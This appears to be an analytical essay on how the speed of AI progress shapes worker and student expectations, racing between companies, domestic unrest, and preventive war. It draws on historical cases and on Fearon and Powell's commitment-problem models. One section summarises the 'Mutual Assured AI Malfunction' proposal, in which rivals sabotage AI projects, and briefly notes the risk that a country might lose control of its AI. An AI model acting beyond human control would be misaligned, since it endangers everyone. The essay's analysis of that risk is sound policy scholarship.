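Ordinary workers don't seem to have joined the competition for wealth in Maresca's model. In *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) analyzed surveys of American workers from December 2024 and December 2025. Workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about eight percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, after adjusting for income and other differences. The textbook response to a threatened job is the opposite, to save more while still earning.

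Some of the worried workers may have been short of money. In 2025, 35% of workers who could afford less than the year before expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who could afford the same. The timing of the expected job loss might matter too. Someone who expects to lose their job in ten years can save more next year, but someone who expects to lose it in March will soon have little to save, and might tell the survey that they expect to save less even if they are saving as much as they can now.

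A forecast can also affect how willing people are to use AI at work. In a 2024 experiment, Aoki, Park and colleagues told some full-time employees that AI could replace 14% of jobs and others 47%, without giving a date (*Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, 2025). Japanese employees who raised their estimates became more willing to use AI at work. Americans didn't, but they expected weaker demand for labour in the short term and thought their own jobs would require less skill. Aoki and colleagues suggest that experience with robots may explain the difference, since research has linked robots to job losses in the United States and to higher employment in Japan.

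Employers respond too, at least in their plans. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), information about automation made firms about five percentage points more likely to plan further training for their staff. But 76% planned to do so without the information, and a firm can plan training without committing any money to it.

Students say that AI is already changing what they study. A poll by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, described in Zhang and Johnson's *AI has students rethinking their majors*, found that 42% of American bachelor's students had reconsidered their main subject because of AI, and 16% of all college students had changed their programme. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 21% of men and 12% of women had switched. The share was highest among students in vocational subjects, at 26%, some of whom may have moved there because manual trades look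 safer. A survey of more than 9,500 students by the education firm EAB, reported in WTOP News' *Q&A* (2026), found a lower share, roughly 10% of those who started college in 2025.

Yet Economic Innovation Group's *How students and recent grads are responding to the rise of AI* didn't find that students were avoiding the degrees most exposed to AI. Both findings could be true if students are moving in opposite directions. Pam Royall, who co-wrote the EAB survey, says some are moving into data science and engineering while others are leaving technology, business and creative subjects. If 8% of students moved into exposed subjects and 8% moved out, 16% would have switched, but the number studying exposed subjects would be the same.

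Many students also expect their future jobs to survive in some form. In Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon's *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (2026), 84% of respondents at Dartmouth College said AI was changing jobs in their intended field rather than eliminating them. But students at an elite university may be unusually confident. Chuan et al.'s *Adapting to AI* (2026) should provide better evidence. They plan to give undergraduates information about AI's effects on different occupations and then track which courses the students take.

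Expecting great change might also affect how honestly people behave. *Anticipating AI Revolution* describes two experiments in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with 105 people in Goma and 180 in Bukavu. Some participants first learned about AI's revolutionary capabilities. Everyone then reported the results of coin flips and could earn money by lying. Nobody can tell whether one lucky report is a lie, but honest groups should report about the same share of winning flips. The participants who had learned about AI reported a significantly higher share.

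The experiments were based on the idea that people who expect society to change completely feel less bound by its present rules. Participants who had learned about AI did find it easier to excuse bad behaviour, but this didn't account for the extra winning flips, so the reason for the apparent dishonesty is unclear. The samples were also small, and small studies that find an effect often overestimate it. Both experiments looked at the effect of expecting a big change, but neither varied how soon it would come, so they don't show whether the expected speed matters.

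### Forecasts that change the outcome

People's responses to a forecast can help make it come true. Cotton-Barratt and Ord worried that safety researchers who kept describing the power of self-improving AI might encourage someone to build it, and so bring about the fast takeoff they feared.

Competition could have the same effect even if the warnings inspire no one. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. The second company has time to catch up in a ten-year takeoff, but in a six-month takeoff the leader finishes as its rival begins. Companies that expect a fast takeoff therefore value being first much more and have more reason to cut safety work that slows them down. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that careful competitors may lower their own standards to keep up. Fear of falling behind might even tempt a state to attack before a rival pulls ahead.

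Whether the forecast comes true depends on how much racing speeds up takeoff. Suppose takeoff lasts six years if companies are careful and two if they race, and that they race whenever they expect it to last less than four. Either forecast then comes true if every company believes it, because they all race if they expect two years and none of them race if they expect six. But if racing could shorten takeoff only to five years, because factories and experiments can't go any faster, a forecast of two years would be wrong even if every company believed it. The companies would have cut their safety work for a much smaller gain than they expected.

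Maresca's model assumes that beliefs don't affect when transformative AI arrives, which leaves out this feedback, although he acknowledges that private investment might link the two. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon cite an estimate that AI investment in the United States will exceed $800 billion in 2026. Investors wouldn't spend that much on a technology they expected to matter only in 2060, and the chips they pay for help it arrive sooner.

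Expectations can affect diffusion in the same way. If students avoid accountancy because they expect AI to take it over, accountants will become scarcer and more expensive, and firms will have more reason to automate the work. Until firms automate it, the students who became accountants anyway will earn more.

A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Amodei and others called for a slowdown in September 2026 because they expected dangerous AI soon. If they succeed, it will arrive later, and critics may say the forecast was wrong.

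People who agree that takeoff should be slow can still disagree about whether AI should arrive early or late. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for a position it attributes to Sam Altman. It argues that takeoff is more likely to be slow if AI arrives soon, and that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* says instead that takeoff will probably be slower if AI arrives later. A government that wanted a slow takeoff would speed up or delay AI depending on which argument it believed.

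## Rapid change and unrest within countries

Some people may fight a change they haven't prepared for. Several social scientists have argued that rapid change causes unrest even when it eventually makes most people richer. On this view, a government may be able to keep the peace by controlling the pace of economic change, even if it can't choose the direction.

### Enclosure and the rate of change

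The economic historian Karl Polanyi made this argument in *The Great Transformation* (1944), using the example of the enclosure of English farmland under the Tudors and early Stuarts. Landlords fenced off open fields and common land and turned much of it into sheep pasture. Sheep need few workers, so many families lost their livelihoods, but wool also created work in spinning and weaving. Polanyi thought the outcome depended on whether farm work disappeared faster than people could find other work.

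Suppose enclosure displaces 10,000 families in a county, and the cloth trade can take on 500 families a year. If enclosure takes 20 years, each family finds work as it leaves the land. If it takes five, the county ends up with the same economy, but 7,500 families are still without work when enclosure ends, and the last of them wait another 15 years for it.

The Crown tried to restrain enclosure from the 1490s to the 1640s. Later historians called the effort futile because enclosure went ahead anyway. Polanyi replied that a law can fail to stop a change and still slow it, and he credited the Crown with slowing enclosure to a pace people could bear.

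The reply is logically sound, but Polanyi had little evidence that the laws slowed enclosure much. Landlords got their own servants onto juries, and ploughing a single furrow across a field could be enough to escape a penalty. The Crown's efforts also failed to prevent Kett's Rebellion in 1549, after which the authorities killed several thousand peasants.

### Losers and uprooted winners

The economist Olson (1963) argued in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* that fast economic growth could destabilise poor countries. Many American officials at the time believed that growth would make these countries stable and protect them from communism. Olson reasoned that growth pulls people out of the families, castes and guilds that used to support and restrain them. People who lose money have an obvious grievance, but those who gain it may also cause trouble because the old elite still holds the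 political power and social prestige. Growth also brings both groups into cities, where they can organise more easily.

The losers can outnumber the winners even while a country gets richer. Suppose five households each earn 10, and after a boom they earn 8, 8, 8, 14 and 22. Average income rises from 10 to 12, but the median falls from 10 to 8. Olson added that rapid growth requires heavy investment, which leaves less to consume, and often brings inflation that raises prices before wages. These points are less certain, because Olson acknowledged that the rich do most of the saving and that other economists disputed whether wages lag behind prices.

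The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006), an essay on Olson's article, calls the argument "at least half right" but some of its examples silly. Russia is one of the better examples, since its economy grew very fast in the last years of the tsars. But Olson also quotes the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who blamed the Russian Revolution on late industrialisation, which had given social tensions time to build up. The revolution is weak evidence for the danger of either speed or delay if it can illustrate both.

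### Demands that outrun institutions

In *Political Order in Changing Societies*, the political scientist Huntington (1968) drew on Olson to explain why modern countries tend to be stable while modernising ones don't. Schools, newspapers and city life give people new wants. A growing economy satisfies some of these wants, and people who can get ahead by finding a better job have less need of politics. Those who can't make demands on the government. If parties, courts and legislatures are too weak to deal with those demands, riots, coups or revolution follow.

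Huntington wrote this as three ratios, which combine into one:

instability = social mobilisation ÷ (economic development × opportunities to get ahead × strength of institutions)

Social mobilisation here means the spread of schooling, media and city life. Nobody can measure the formula's terms well enough to calculate with them, but it shows why speed matters. If mobilisation doubles and nothing else changes, instability doubles, but it stays the same if institutions also become twice as strong. Speed is dangerous only because wants spread faster than countries can build institutions, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's account of asymmetric acceleration.

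Huntington thought this explained why Asia, Africa and Latin America were so turbulent after 1945. By one historian's dating, England took 183 years to establish a modernising leadership, from 1649 to 1832. The 21 countries that began in the early twentieth century took an average of 29 years. England could deal with one crisis at a time, whereas the newer states had to centralise authority, unite a nation and admit new groups to politics all at once. In South Korea, literacy rose from under 20% in 1945 to over 60% by the early 1960s, and the law schools produced about 18 times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. Students were the main source of the unrest that followed.

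### Patience that runs out

Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, imagine a driver stuck in traffic in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. When the other lane starts to move, the driver cheers up, expecting to move soon too. But if only the other lane keeps moving, the driver eventually becomes furious and may cross the line illegally. People left behind by a boom may likewise welcome their neighbours' success at first, as a sign that their own turn is coming.

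A 1961 survey of Rio de Janeiro's favelas provides some evidence of this early patience. Nearly half of residents said their lives had got worse over the past five years, and another three in ten said they were much the same. Yet most thought industrial growth had benefited people like them, mainly because it had created jobs for friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians.

Patience can run out without a triggering event, just because people have waited too long. Their rulers get no warning because people seemed content until then. Patience may never develop if one ethnic group or foreign investors take most of the gains, since other people don't expect their turn to come. The theory doesn't predict how long people will wait, so it is easier to apply after a revolt has happened.

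This is also a weaker argument for slow change than Polanyi's. Suppose people will wait ten years. If the gains reach most of them within five, the boom passes peacefully, but if the gains take 20 years, people lose patience halfway through. Unrest is less likely when the gains spread quickly, so slowing the whole process could cause the unrest it was meant to prevent.

### Threshing machines

In 1830, farm workers in England rebelled against new threshing machines, which separated grain from straw. Workers had done this by hand in the winter months, when there was little other work. They burned farmhouses, sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing" and, above all, smashed the machines. Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019) quotes a count of 3,000 riots in two years, the largest wave of unrest in England since 1700.

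In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) collected data on where farmers were using the machines to find out whether they caused the riots. Areas with more machines had more riots, but that could have been a coincidence, or farmers might have bought machines where they already had trouble with their workers. Caprettini and Voth therefore used the share of heavy soil in each parish to predict how many machines the parish would have. Heavy soil is good for wheat, which made threshing machines more useful, and disputes with workers couldn't affect the soil. Parishes with more heavy soil had more riots.

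This is good evidence that the machines were an important cause, provided heavy soil didn't lead to riots in some other way. For instance, wheat-growing parishes might have had lower wages or fewer jobs in winter even without machines.

Caprettini and Voth's study compares places with more and fewer machines, rather than places that adopted the same number at different speeds, so it isn't evidence that the machines arrived too fast. The riots also came at least 40 years after the machines were invented. A January 2017 draft of the study dates the invention to the 1780s and the machines' spread to the Napoleonic Wars and the years after.

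Whether workers could find other jobs mattered more. There was less rioting where they could, and machines caused more trouble where enclosure had already made people poor. Polanyi would have expected both results, but a parish with no other employer may still not have one 40 years later. Voth told the American Economic Association that societies should let technology make them more productive and use welfare systems to support people who lose out.

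A working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that areas with riots adopted new technology and registered patents more slowly for decades afterwards. If the riots caused this, they slowed change locally, as Polanyi credited the Crown with doing across the country.

### Chinese imports

A larger and more recent shock came from trade. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to imports from China. Areas whose factories made competing goods had higher unemployment and lower wages, and more people there stopped looking for work.

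In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues then studied how such places voted between 2000 and 2016. The study covered 432 congressional districts, according to Benevit's *What are the political consequences of the growing exposure to imports*. To avoid attributing the effects of local problems to Chinese imports, the researchers used only the part of import growth that didn't depend on conditions in the United States.

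Autor and colleagues describe their evidence of an ideological realignment as "strong though not definitive". The realignment began before the 2016 election, so Donald Trump's campaign can't have started it. In an earlier version of their paper, they found that exposed districts with a white majority or a Republican representative became much more likely to elect a conservative Republican. Exposed districts with a non-white majority or a Democratic representative became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both kinds of district, and exposed counties moved towards the Republicans in presidential elections, according to the published version.

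Electing more extreme representatives is far less severe than burning farmhouses. But the result shows that a shock can change politics long after the first factories close, even in a rich democracy with unemployment insurance and regular elections.

### Separating speed from size

A larger loss over the same period is also a faster one, so researchers who compare badly hit places with lightly hit ones can't tell whether the size or the speed of the loss matters. Three imaginary towns, each with an industry that employs 2,000 people, show what researchers would need to separate the two.

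| Town | Jobs lost | Period | Jobs lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 5 years | 200 |
| B | 1,000 | 20 years | 50 |
| C | 250 | 5 years | 50 |

Comparing A with B would isolate the effect of speed. The work on Chinese imports is more like comparing A with C, where A's loss is both larger and faster, so it doesn't separate the effect of speed from the effect of size. The threshing-machine study has the same limitation.

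There is good reason to expect A to suffer more than B. Suppose 5% of the industry's workers retire or leave for other jobs each year. In B, employers can cut all 1,000 jobs by not replacing them. In A, only about 400 leave in time, so employers have to dismiss the other 600. But B also loses 1,000 jobs, and the loss falls on young people who would have filled them. They may be no less angry than the workers dismissed in A.

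Huntington cited a correlation of 0.647, across 67 countries, between political instability from 1955 to 1961 and the rate of change from 1935 to 1962 in measures such as schooling, radios, city living and infant mortality. The correlation is strong, but such measures usually change fastest in poor countries, because a small number of schools or radios is easier to double. Many of these countries also had colonial rulers or deep ethnic divisions, which Huntington thought predicted insurgency better than poverty did. Rapid change may therefore have contributed little to the instability.

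In *Does Modernization Breed Revolution?*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (1973) objected that researchers should look at whether unrest rises when change speeds up within the same country. He and his colleagues did this for France since 1830 and found that collective violence tended to be lower in periods of rapid urbanisation. He also cited Ted Gurr's study of about 1,000 episodes of strife in 114 countries and territories in the early 1960s. In that study, discrimination, religious divisions, foreign support for dissidents and doubts about the regime's legitimacy explained much more of the strife than the pace of industrialisation or urbanisation did.

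Tilly thought that large changes matter mainly because they affect who can organise. To challenge a government, a group needs money, members and some control over them, and being uprooted can destroy all of these. The first European revolution of 1848 began in poor, agricultural Sicily, not in the industrialising parts of France, Germany or England. *Modernization as a Factor of Revolutionary Destabilization in Historical Process* replies that Tilly accepted that industrialisation and urbanisation indirectly affect the chance of revolution. He did, but an indirect effect may take decades to appear and needn't be larger when change is faster.

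The evidence from France is also inconclusive, since its cities may have grown fastest in good years, when fewer people had reason to riot. A thesis by Kelley on 27 European societies comes closer to isolating the effect of speed. Kelley found that the rate of social and economic change affected stability only in societies that hadn't yet reached a high level of modernisation. In the less developed societies, instability was greater when social mobilisation outpaced economic growth, even after allowing for repression and the strength of institutions.

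Olson likewise expected his theory to fit countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia least well, because their institutions had developed during rapid change. The case that speed causes unrest is therefore weakest for the rich countries where companies are building AI. But none of those countries has experienced growth anywhere near as fast as some forecasters expect from AI, so their past stability is only limited reassurance.

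### Stagnation causes unrest too

The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that slow growth is dangerous. In his account, people compare their lives with their own past and with other people's. When incomes rise, most people are better off than they were and worry less about how they compare with their neighbours. When incomes stagnate, people can get ahead only at someone else's expense, and they become less tolerant and less committed to democracy. Friedman treated the Great Depression in the United States as an exception, because it led to the New Deal.

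Some of Huntington's own data support Friedman. In the 1950s, countries with faster economic growth tended to have fewer deaths from domestic political violence, with a correlation of −0.43 across 53 countries. Five of the six slowest-growing countries had at least ten deaths per million people between 1950 and 1962, while none of the seven fastest-growing did. Huntington pointed out that rich countries were both less violent and faster-growing, and that the correlation was only −0.07 among 34 poorer countries. This objection is fair, and it also applies to the figure of 0.647, which mixes rich and poor countries too. Violence can also cause low growth by destroying property and scaring off investors.

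Japan and West Germany grew very quickly after 1945 and remained peaceful. The American Interest attributes this to clear rules, which the Allies largely imposed, and to the wartime destruction of established interest groups. Other countries on Huntington's list of fast growers with little violence, such as the Soviet Union and Romania, were dictatorships. Kelley found that repression seemed to prevent unrest in many cases, so the lack of riots in these dictatorships doesn't show that people were coping well.

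Growth followed by a sudden downturn may cause more unrest than steady growth or stagnation. Huntington lists France in 1788–89, Russia in 1915–17 and Cuba in 1952–53 as cases where this happened before a revolution or revolt. Olson thought this pattern was compatible with his theory, since growth could create the discontent and a slump could determine when it broke out.

Olson and Friedman disagree less than they appear to. In the five-household example, average income grows by 20%, but most households get poorer. Olson would expect trouble because the economy is changing fast, and Friedman would expect it because most people's living standards are falling. A fast transition that raises nearly everyone's income would worry Friedman much less.

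### What AI has done to jobs so far

The American economy has some of the features that worried Olson. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than there would have been if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

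The report names AI as a possible cause. AI probably didn't start the decline, because GPT-4 had come out only a month before April 2023 and few employers could have replaced staff with it by then. Some firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates had risen. The estimate of 1.5 million, unlike the fall of 700,000, depends on the assumption that the old trend would otherwise have continued.

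Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a newsletter essay from May 2026, found hardly any sign that AI had affected the employment figures. Recent graduates had slightly higher unemployment than workers in general, but that had been true since late 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. These findings are compatible with the missing jobs, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a restaurant counts as employed.

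In town B, gradual job loss takes the form of reduced hiring. This spares people who already have careers, and the young people who can't find work have no shared employer or closing date to protest about. But they can see AI companies and their investors getting rich. It is unclear whether they expect to prosper later themselves, and Hirschman and Rothschild's theory suggests that their present mood is a poor predictor of how they will feel in five years.

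### Forecasts of a backlash

Free Systems distinguishes anxiety about AI from a backlash, in which angry voters demand specific and punitive policies. In a Fox News poll that let people name the most important issue in their own words, at most 1% named AI. State bills about AI and work were modest, and mostly limited how employers could monitor staff or let software decide whom to hire and fire. The poll and the bills came before the attack on Hugging Face and the calls for a slowdown, but opposition to data centres was already growing.

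The essay predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people blame AI. The threshold, which the author admits is arbitrary, is based on estimates that one extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, so a two-point rise would have been enough to change the result in 2024. In today's labour force, two points is about 3.4 million people, more than twice the number of missing white-collar jobs.

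Those estimates come mostly from periods when unemployment rose as the economy shrank. If AI makes the economy grow while jobs disappear, voters might blame the government less, or they might be angrier because others are doing so well. The effect could also spread well beyond those who lose work, because people judge the economy partly by what happens to friends, neighbours and others like them.

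In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. If AI capabilities keep doubling every four months, they will grow about 250-fold by then, and McGuire expects the disruption to affect many voters personally. But a 250-fold improvement in a model doesn't mean 250 times as many lost jobs, and McGuire's only evidence about voters is that 46% view AI negatively and 26% positively. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* also predicts, based on a survey of beliefs, that politicians could easily exploit existing divisions over AI.

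Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly, according to Free Systems. That would probably fall short of the two-point threshold, while the 10 to 20% that Amodei warned of within five years would far exceed it. The economists were much less sure about the long run, and their forecasts for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 ranged from about 45% to 65% under rapid progress.

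None of these forecasts addresses whether it matters how quickly unemployment rises. A rise of two percentage points in one year would be a recession that everyone noticed. Over ten years, the same rise would be 0.2 points a year, and people might get used to it as they do to warmer weather. Free Systems proposes that AI companies publish data on how their systems displace workers, and that policies take effect automatically when displacement reaches a set level. If the data showed how quickly each area lost jobs as well as how many it lost, researchers could compare real towns like A and B.

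## Rapid shifts of power between states

The evidence that fast change causes unrest within countries is mixed. There is a more precise argument that fast change can cause wars between countries, because a state that expects to fall behind quickly has a reason to attack while it is still strong.

### The commitment problem

War is wasteful, so two states could in principle divide whatever they are fighting over in a way that left both better off than a war would. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason they sometimes fight anyway is the commitment problem. A rising state wants to avoid a war while it is weak, so it may offer its stronger rival generous terms. But once it is strong it can demand better terms for itself, and there is no world government to hold it to its promise. The declining state can foresee this and may prefer to fight now.

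The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't think its rival will ever attack. Fearon gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it wouldn't have invaded the United States, but it could have used its control of oil to drive a much harder bargain.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that speed is central to this argument. Suppose two states compete for a prize worth 1 in each period, such as the revenue from a disputed province. The most the rising state can offer today is the whole prize. From tomorrow it will offer only just enough to prevent a war, which is whatever the declining state could then get by fighting. The declining state therefore attacks if its payoff from war today is greater than the whole of today's prize plus the discounted payoff from war tomorrow:

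Wₜ > 1 + δWₜ₊₁

Here Wₜ is the declining state's payoff from a war in period t, and δ is the discount factor, the value of a gain next period relative to the same gain now. If the winner keeps the prize forever, Wₜ = pₜ/(1 − δ) − c, where pₜ is the declining state's chance of winning and c is its cost of fighting.

### A sudden fall and a gradual one

Suppose a disputed prize yields 1 each period and the discount factor is 0.9, so the prize is worth 10 in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). War costs the declining state 1. If it has a 60% chance of winning now, war is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If that chance will drop to 30% next period, war will then be worth only 2, so peace now is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The declining state therefore attacks, even though its rival would give up this period's entire yield to prevent it.

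If the declining state's chance of winning instead falls by five percentage points each period, it still ends at 30%, but the state never has a reason to attack.

| Chance of winning, this period and next | War now | Peace, at most | Share of today's prize needed to prevent war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 55% | 5.0 | 5.05 | 0.95 |
| 55%, 50% | 4.5 | 4.60 | 0.90 |
| 50%, 45% | 4.0 | 4.15 | 0.85 |
| 45%, 40% | 3.5 | 3.70 | 0.80 |
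| 40%, 35% | 3.0 | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| 35%, 30% | 2.5 | 2.80 | 0.70 |
| 60%, 30% (sudden) | 5.0 | 2.80 | 3.20 |

During the gradual decline, the rising state can keep the peace by handing over most of the prize each period. With the sudden fall, it would need to hand over 3.2 times the whole prize. It can't make up the difference by promising larger shares later, because once its rival's chance of winning is down to 30%, a fifth of the prize each period is enough to keep the peace, and the rising state has no reason to give more.

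### When slow decline still leads to war

The gradual path in the table only narrowly avoids war. Starting from 60%, a fall of more than about 5.6 points in one period would cause a war. A stronger state would fight over a smaller fall, because it already expects most of the prize and its rival has little left to offer. At 80%, war is worth 7 to the state, while peace is worth at most 6.85 if it faces a fall of five points.

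The result also depends on who makes the offers. In one version of Powell's model, the declining state makes them and so keeps what both sides gain by not fighting. If a war would also reduce the rival's payoff by 1, peace after the sudden fall is worth up to 4.6 to the declining state. That is still less than 5, but the state would now tolerate a one-period fall of 25 points.

Krainin (2015) found that relatively slow shifts in power can cause a war if they persist, and that the war may come after a delay. The example can also produce a delay. If the declining state knows its chance of winning will stay at 60% for five periods and then halve, it can wait, because peace is worth up to 5.5 until the last of those periods. It then attacks just before its chance falls. For AI, the most dangerous period would therefore be shortly before an expected takeoff.

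The more destructive a war would be, the larger the sudden shift in power needed to cause it. For very patient states, Powell's condition for such a shift to cause war becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the fall must exceed 25 percentage points. If it destroys half, no fall is large enough.

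All these results assume that each state acts as a single decision-maker, that both know each side's chances in a war and what each would lose by fighting, and that they can divide the prize in any proportion. They also assume that the shift in power will happen whatever the two states do, which may not be true of AI. Fearon pointed out that a rising state can have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. A country that led in AI might therefore have a selfish reason to slow down or share its technology. It would also have to convince its rivals that it wasn't racing ahead in secret.

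### Power shifts in history

Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". According to Levy, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to stop Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, which made Russia look like the aggressor. Barry Posen argues in *Putin's Preventive War* (2025) that the invasion of Ukraine is consistent with the same logic. He lists other cases since 1945, including China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956.

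Such lists leave out power shifts that passed peacefully. Randall Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) found that power shifts only sometimes led to war. It also found that authoritarian leaders of declining states tended to choose preventive war, but that no democracy had ever started one. Posen's example of Israel in 1956 seems to contradict this, though Schweller was mainly concerned with dominant powers facing a challenger.

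Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, compared twelve shifts among the great powers between 1860 and 1945. He concluded that war was likely if the declining state had a manoeuvre strategy, which aims for a quick victory, but that the shift passed peacefully if that state planned to wear its enemy down. Twelve cases can't establish much, but the finding fits the model, because a state that expects a short war also expects to lose less by fighting.

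Neither Schweller's explanation nor Lee's relies on how fast power shifted. The arrival of nuclear weapons is a better test of speed, since a first bomb changes a country's position very quickly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country. This could mean that sudden shifts are less dangerous than the model implies, or that American leaders thought a war would be worse than accepting the shift, which the model allows for. History is therefore good evidence that leaders worry about decline, but weak evidence that a slower decline would have prevented particular wars.

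### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* applies this kind of reasoning to AI. Its authors are an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of an AI data company. They expect that if one country tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals will sabotage the project. The rivals would fear that the country might succeed and dictate terms to everyone else, or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone.

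Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Saboteurs could start by spying on a project, then secretly corrupt its data or make its chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might not notice the tampering. If secret sabotage didn't work, the saboteurs could openly attack the project's power supply or cooling systems with malicious software and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

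Data centres would be difficult to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They think countries that understand this will hold back, producing a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. To keep it stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities, agreeing on what each kind of attack would mean, and allowing inspections so that countries don't bomb facilities that only run chatbots.

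*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument into three claims. China would have to expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, it would have to be willing to sabotage the project for that reason, and the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war. If the first claim had an 80% chance of being true, and each later claim had an 80% chance given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all three were true would be about 51%.

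The third claim seems the weakest. A country may retaliate if sabotage, which is supposed to replace war, destroys a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Secret attacks also make deterrence harder, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify.

Sabotage also depends on the speed of takeoff. A gradual takeoff gives spies longer to find a project, but there may never be a moment when an attack is obviously justified, since each new model is only slightly better than the last. If takeoff lasts a few weeks, a rival may find out too late to stop it. A government that expects a takeoff this fast might therefore attack early, on weak evidence.

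Critics have proposed less aggressive alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances between rivals and greater resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, and proposes that the United States prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries develop. This plan involves neither winning the race nor slowing it, so it would still be useful if attempts to do either failed.

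### Would AI shift power that far?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays with differing views on how dangerous the race is. Fearon, one of the contributors, doubts that AI could shift military power enough to cause the kind of war he described in 1995. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon thinks this would remain true even if its enemies had superintelligence.

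To overcome nuclear deterrence, an attacker would need to destroy every enemy weapon at once or block every retaliatory strike. Such an attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it. The defender could also add decoys, choose its attack routes at random, or hide bombs in the attacker's cities. If Fearon is right, AI would do little to weaken a nuclear state's ability to protect its vital interests, and war would still do enormous harm. AI would pose a greater risk to states without nuclear weapons, and in disputes over less important territory.

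Even if Fearon is right, speed matters because defenders need time to respond. A state whose submarines become easier to find can build decoys or move the submarines to safer waters, but this might take years. If the detection system arrives in months, the state is vulnerable in the meantime. Fearon accepts that time lags could matter and that shorter timelines would plausibly increase the risk of panicked responses.

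Leaders could start a war over AI even if they are wrong about it. Karl Mueller's essay in the same collection stresses that they act on what they believe the technology can do. Even believing that there is a small chance of a large shift in power might be enough to make them attack. Suppose the declining state in the earlier example thinks there is a 20% chance that its odds of winning will drop from 60% to 30% next period, and an 80% chance that they won't change. Peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5) = 4.96, slightly less than the 5 it expects from war. The rising state might also fail to offer enough to prevent the attack if it doesn't expect a takeoff and doesn't know that its rival does.

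RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, judges the absolute probability of a preventive war over AI to be low, but thinks it would be highest if leaders believed that AI would bring explosive growth and expected the change to be rapid. The newsletter Import AI saw a dilemma in this. Explaining powerful AI to policymakers could make them more likely to attack, but keeping them ignorant is also dangerous because they might learn about it suddenly during a crisis.

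*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) offers a little evidence of how officials might react. It describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of general AI. Those who thought the first country to develop it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants didn't have to live with the consequences of their advice, so real leaders might be more cautious.

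### The case for getting it over with

Sarah Kreps argues that a long transition is more dangerous than a short one. As long as governments don't know how advanced a rival's AI is or what the rival would do with it, they may assume the worst. Kreps compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also hopes general AI would eventually help governments predict how their rivals would react, and so avoid starting wars by mistake.

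The length of the transition matters if each year carries some risk of war. At 2% a year, the total risk is about 10% over five years and 33% over twenty. But faster progress could make each year more dangerous. If the annual risk were about 7.8%, roughly four times as high, a five-year transition would be as likely to lead to war as a twenty-year one at 2%.

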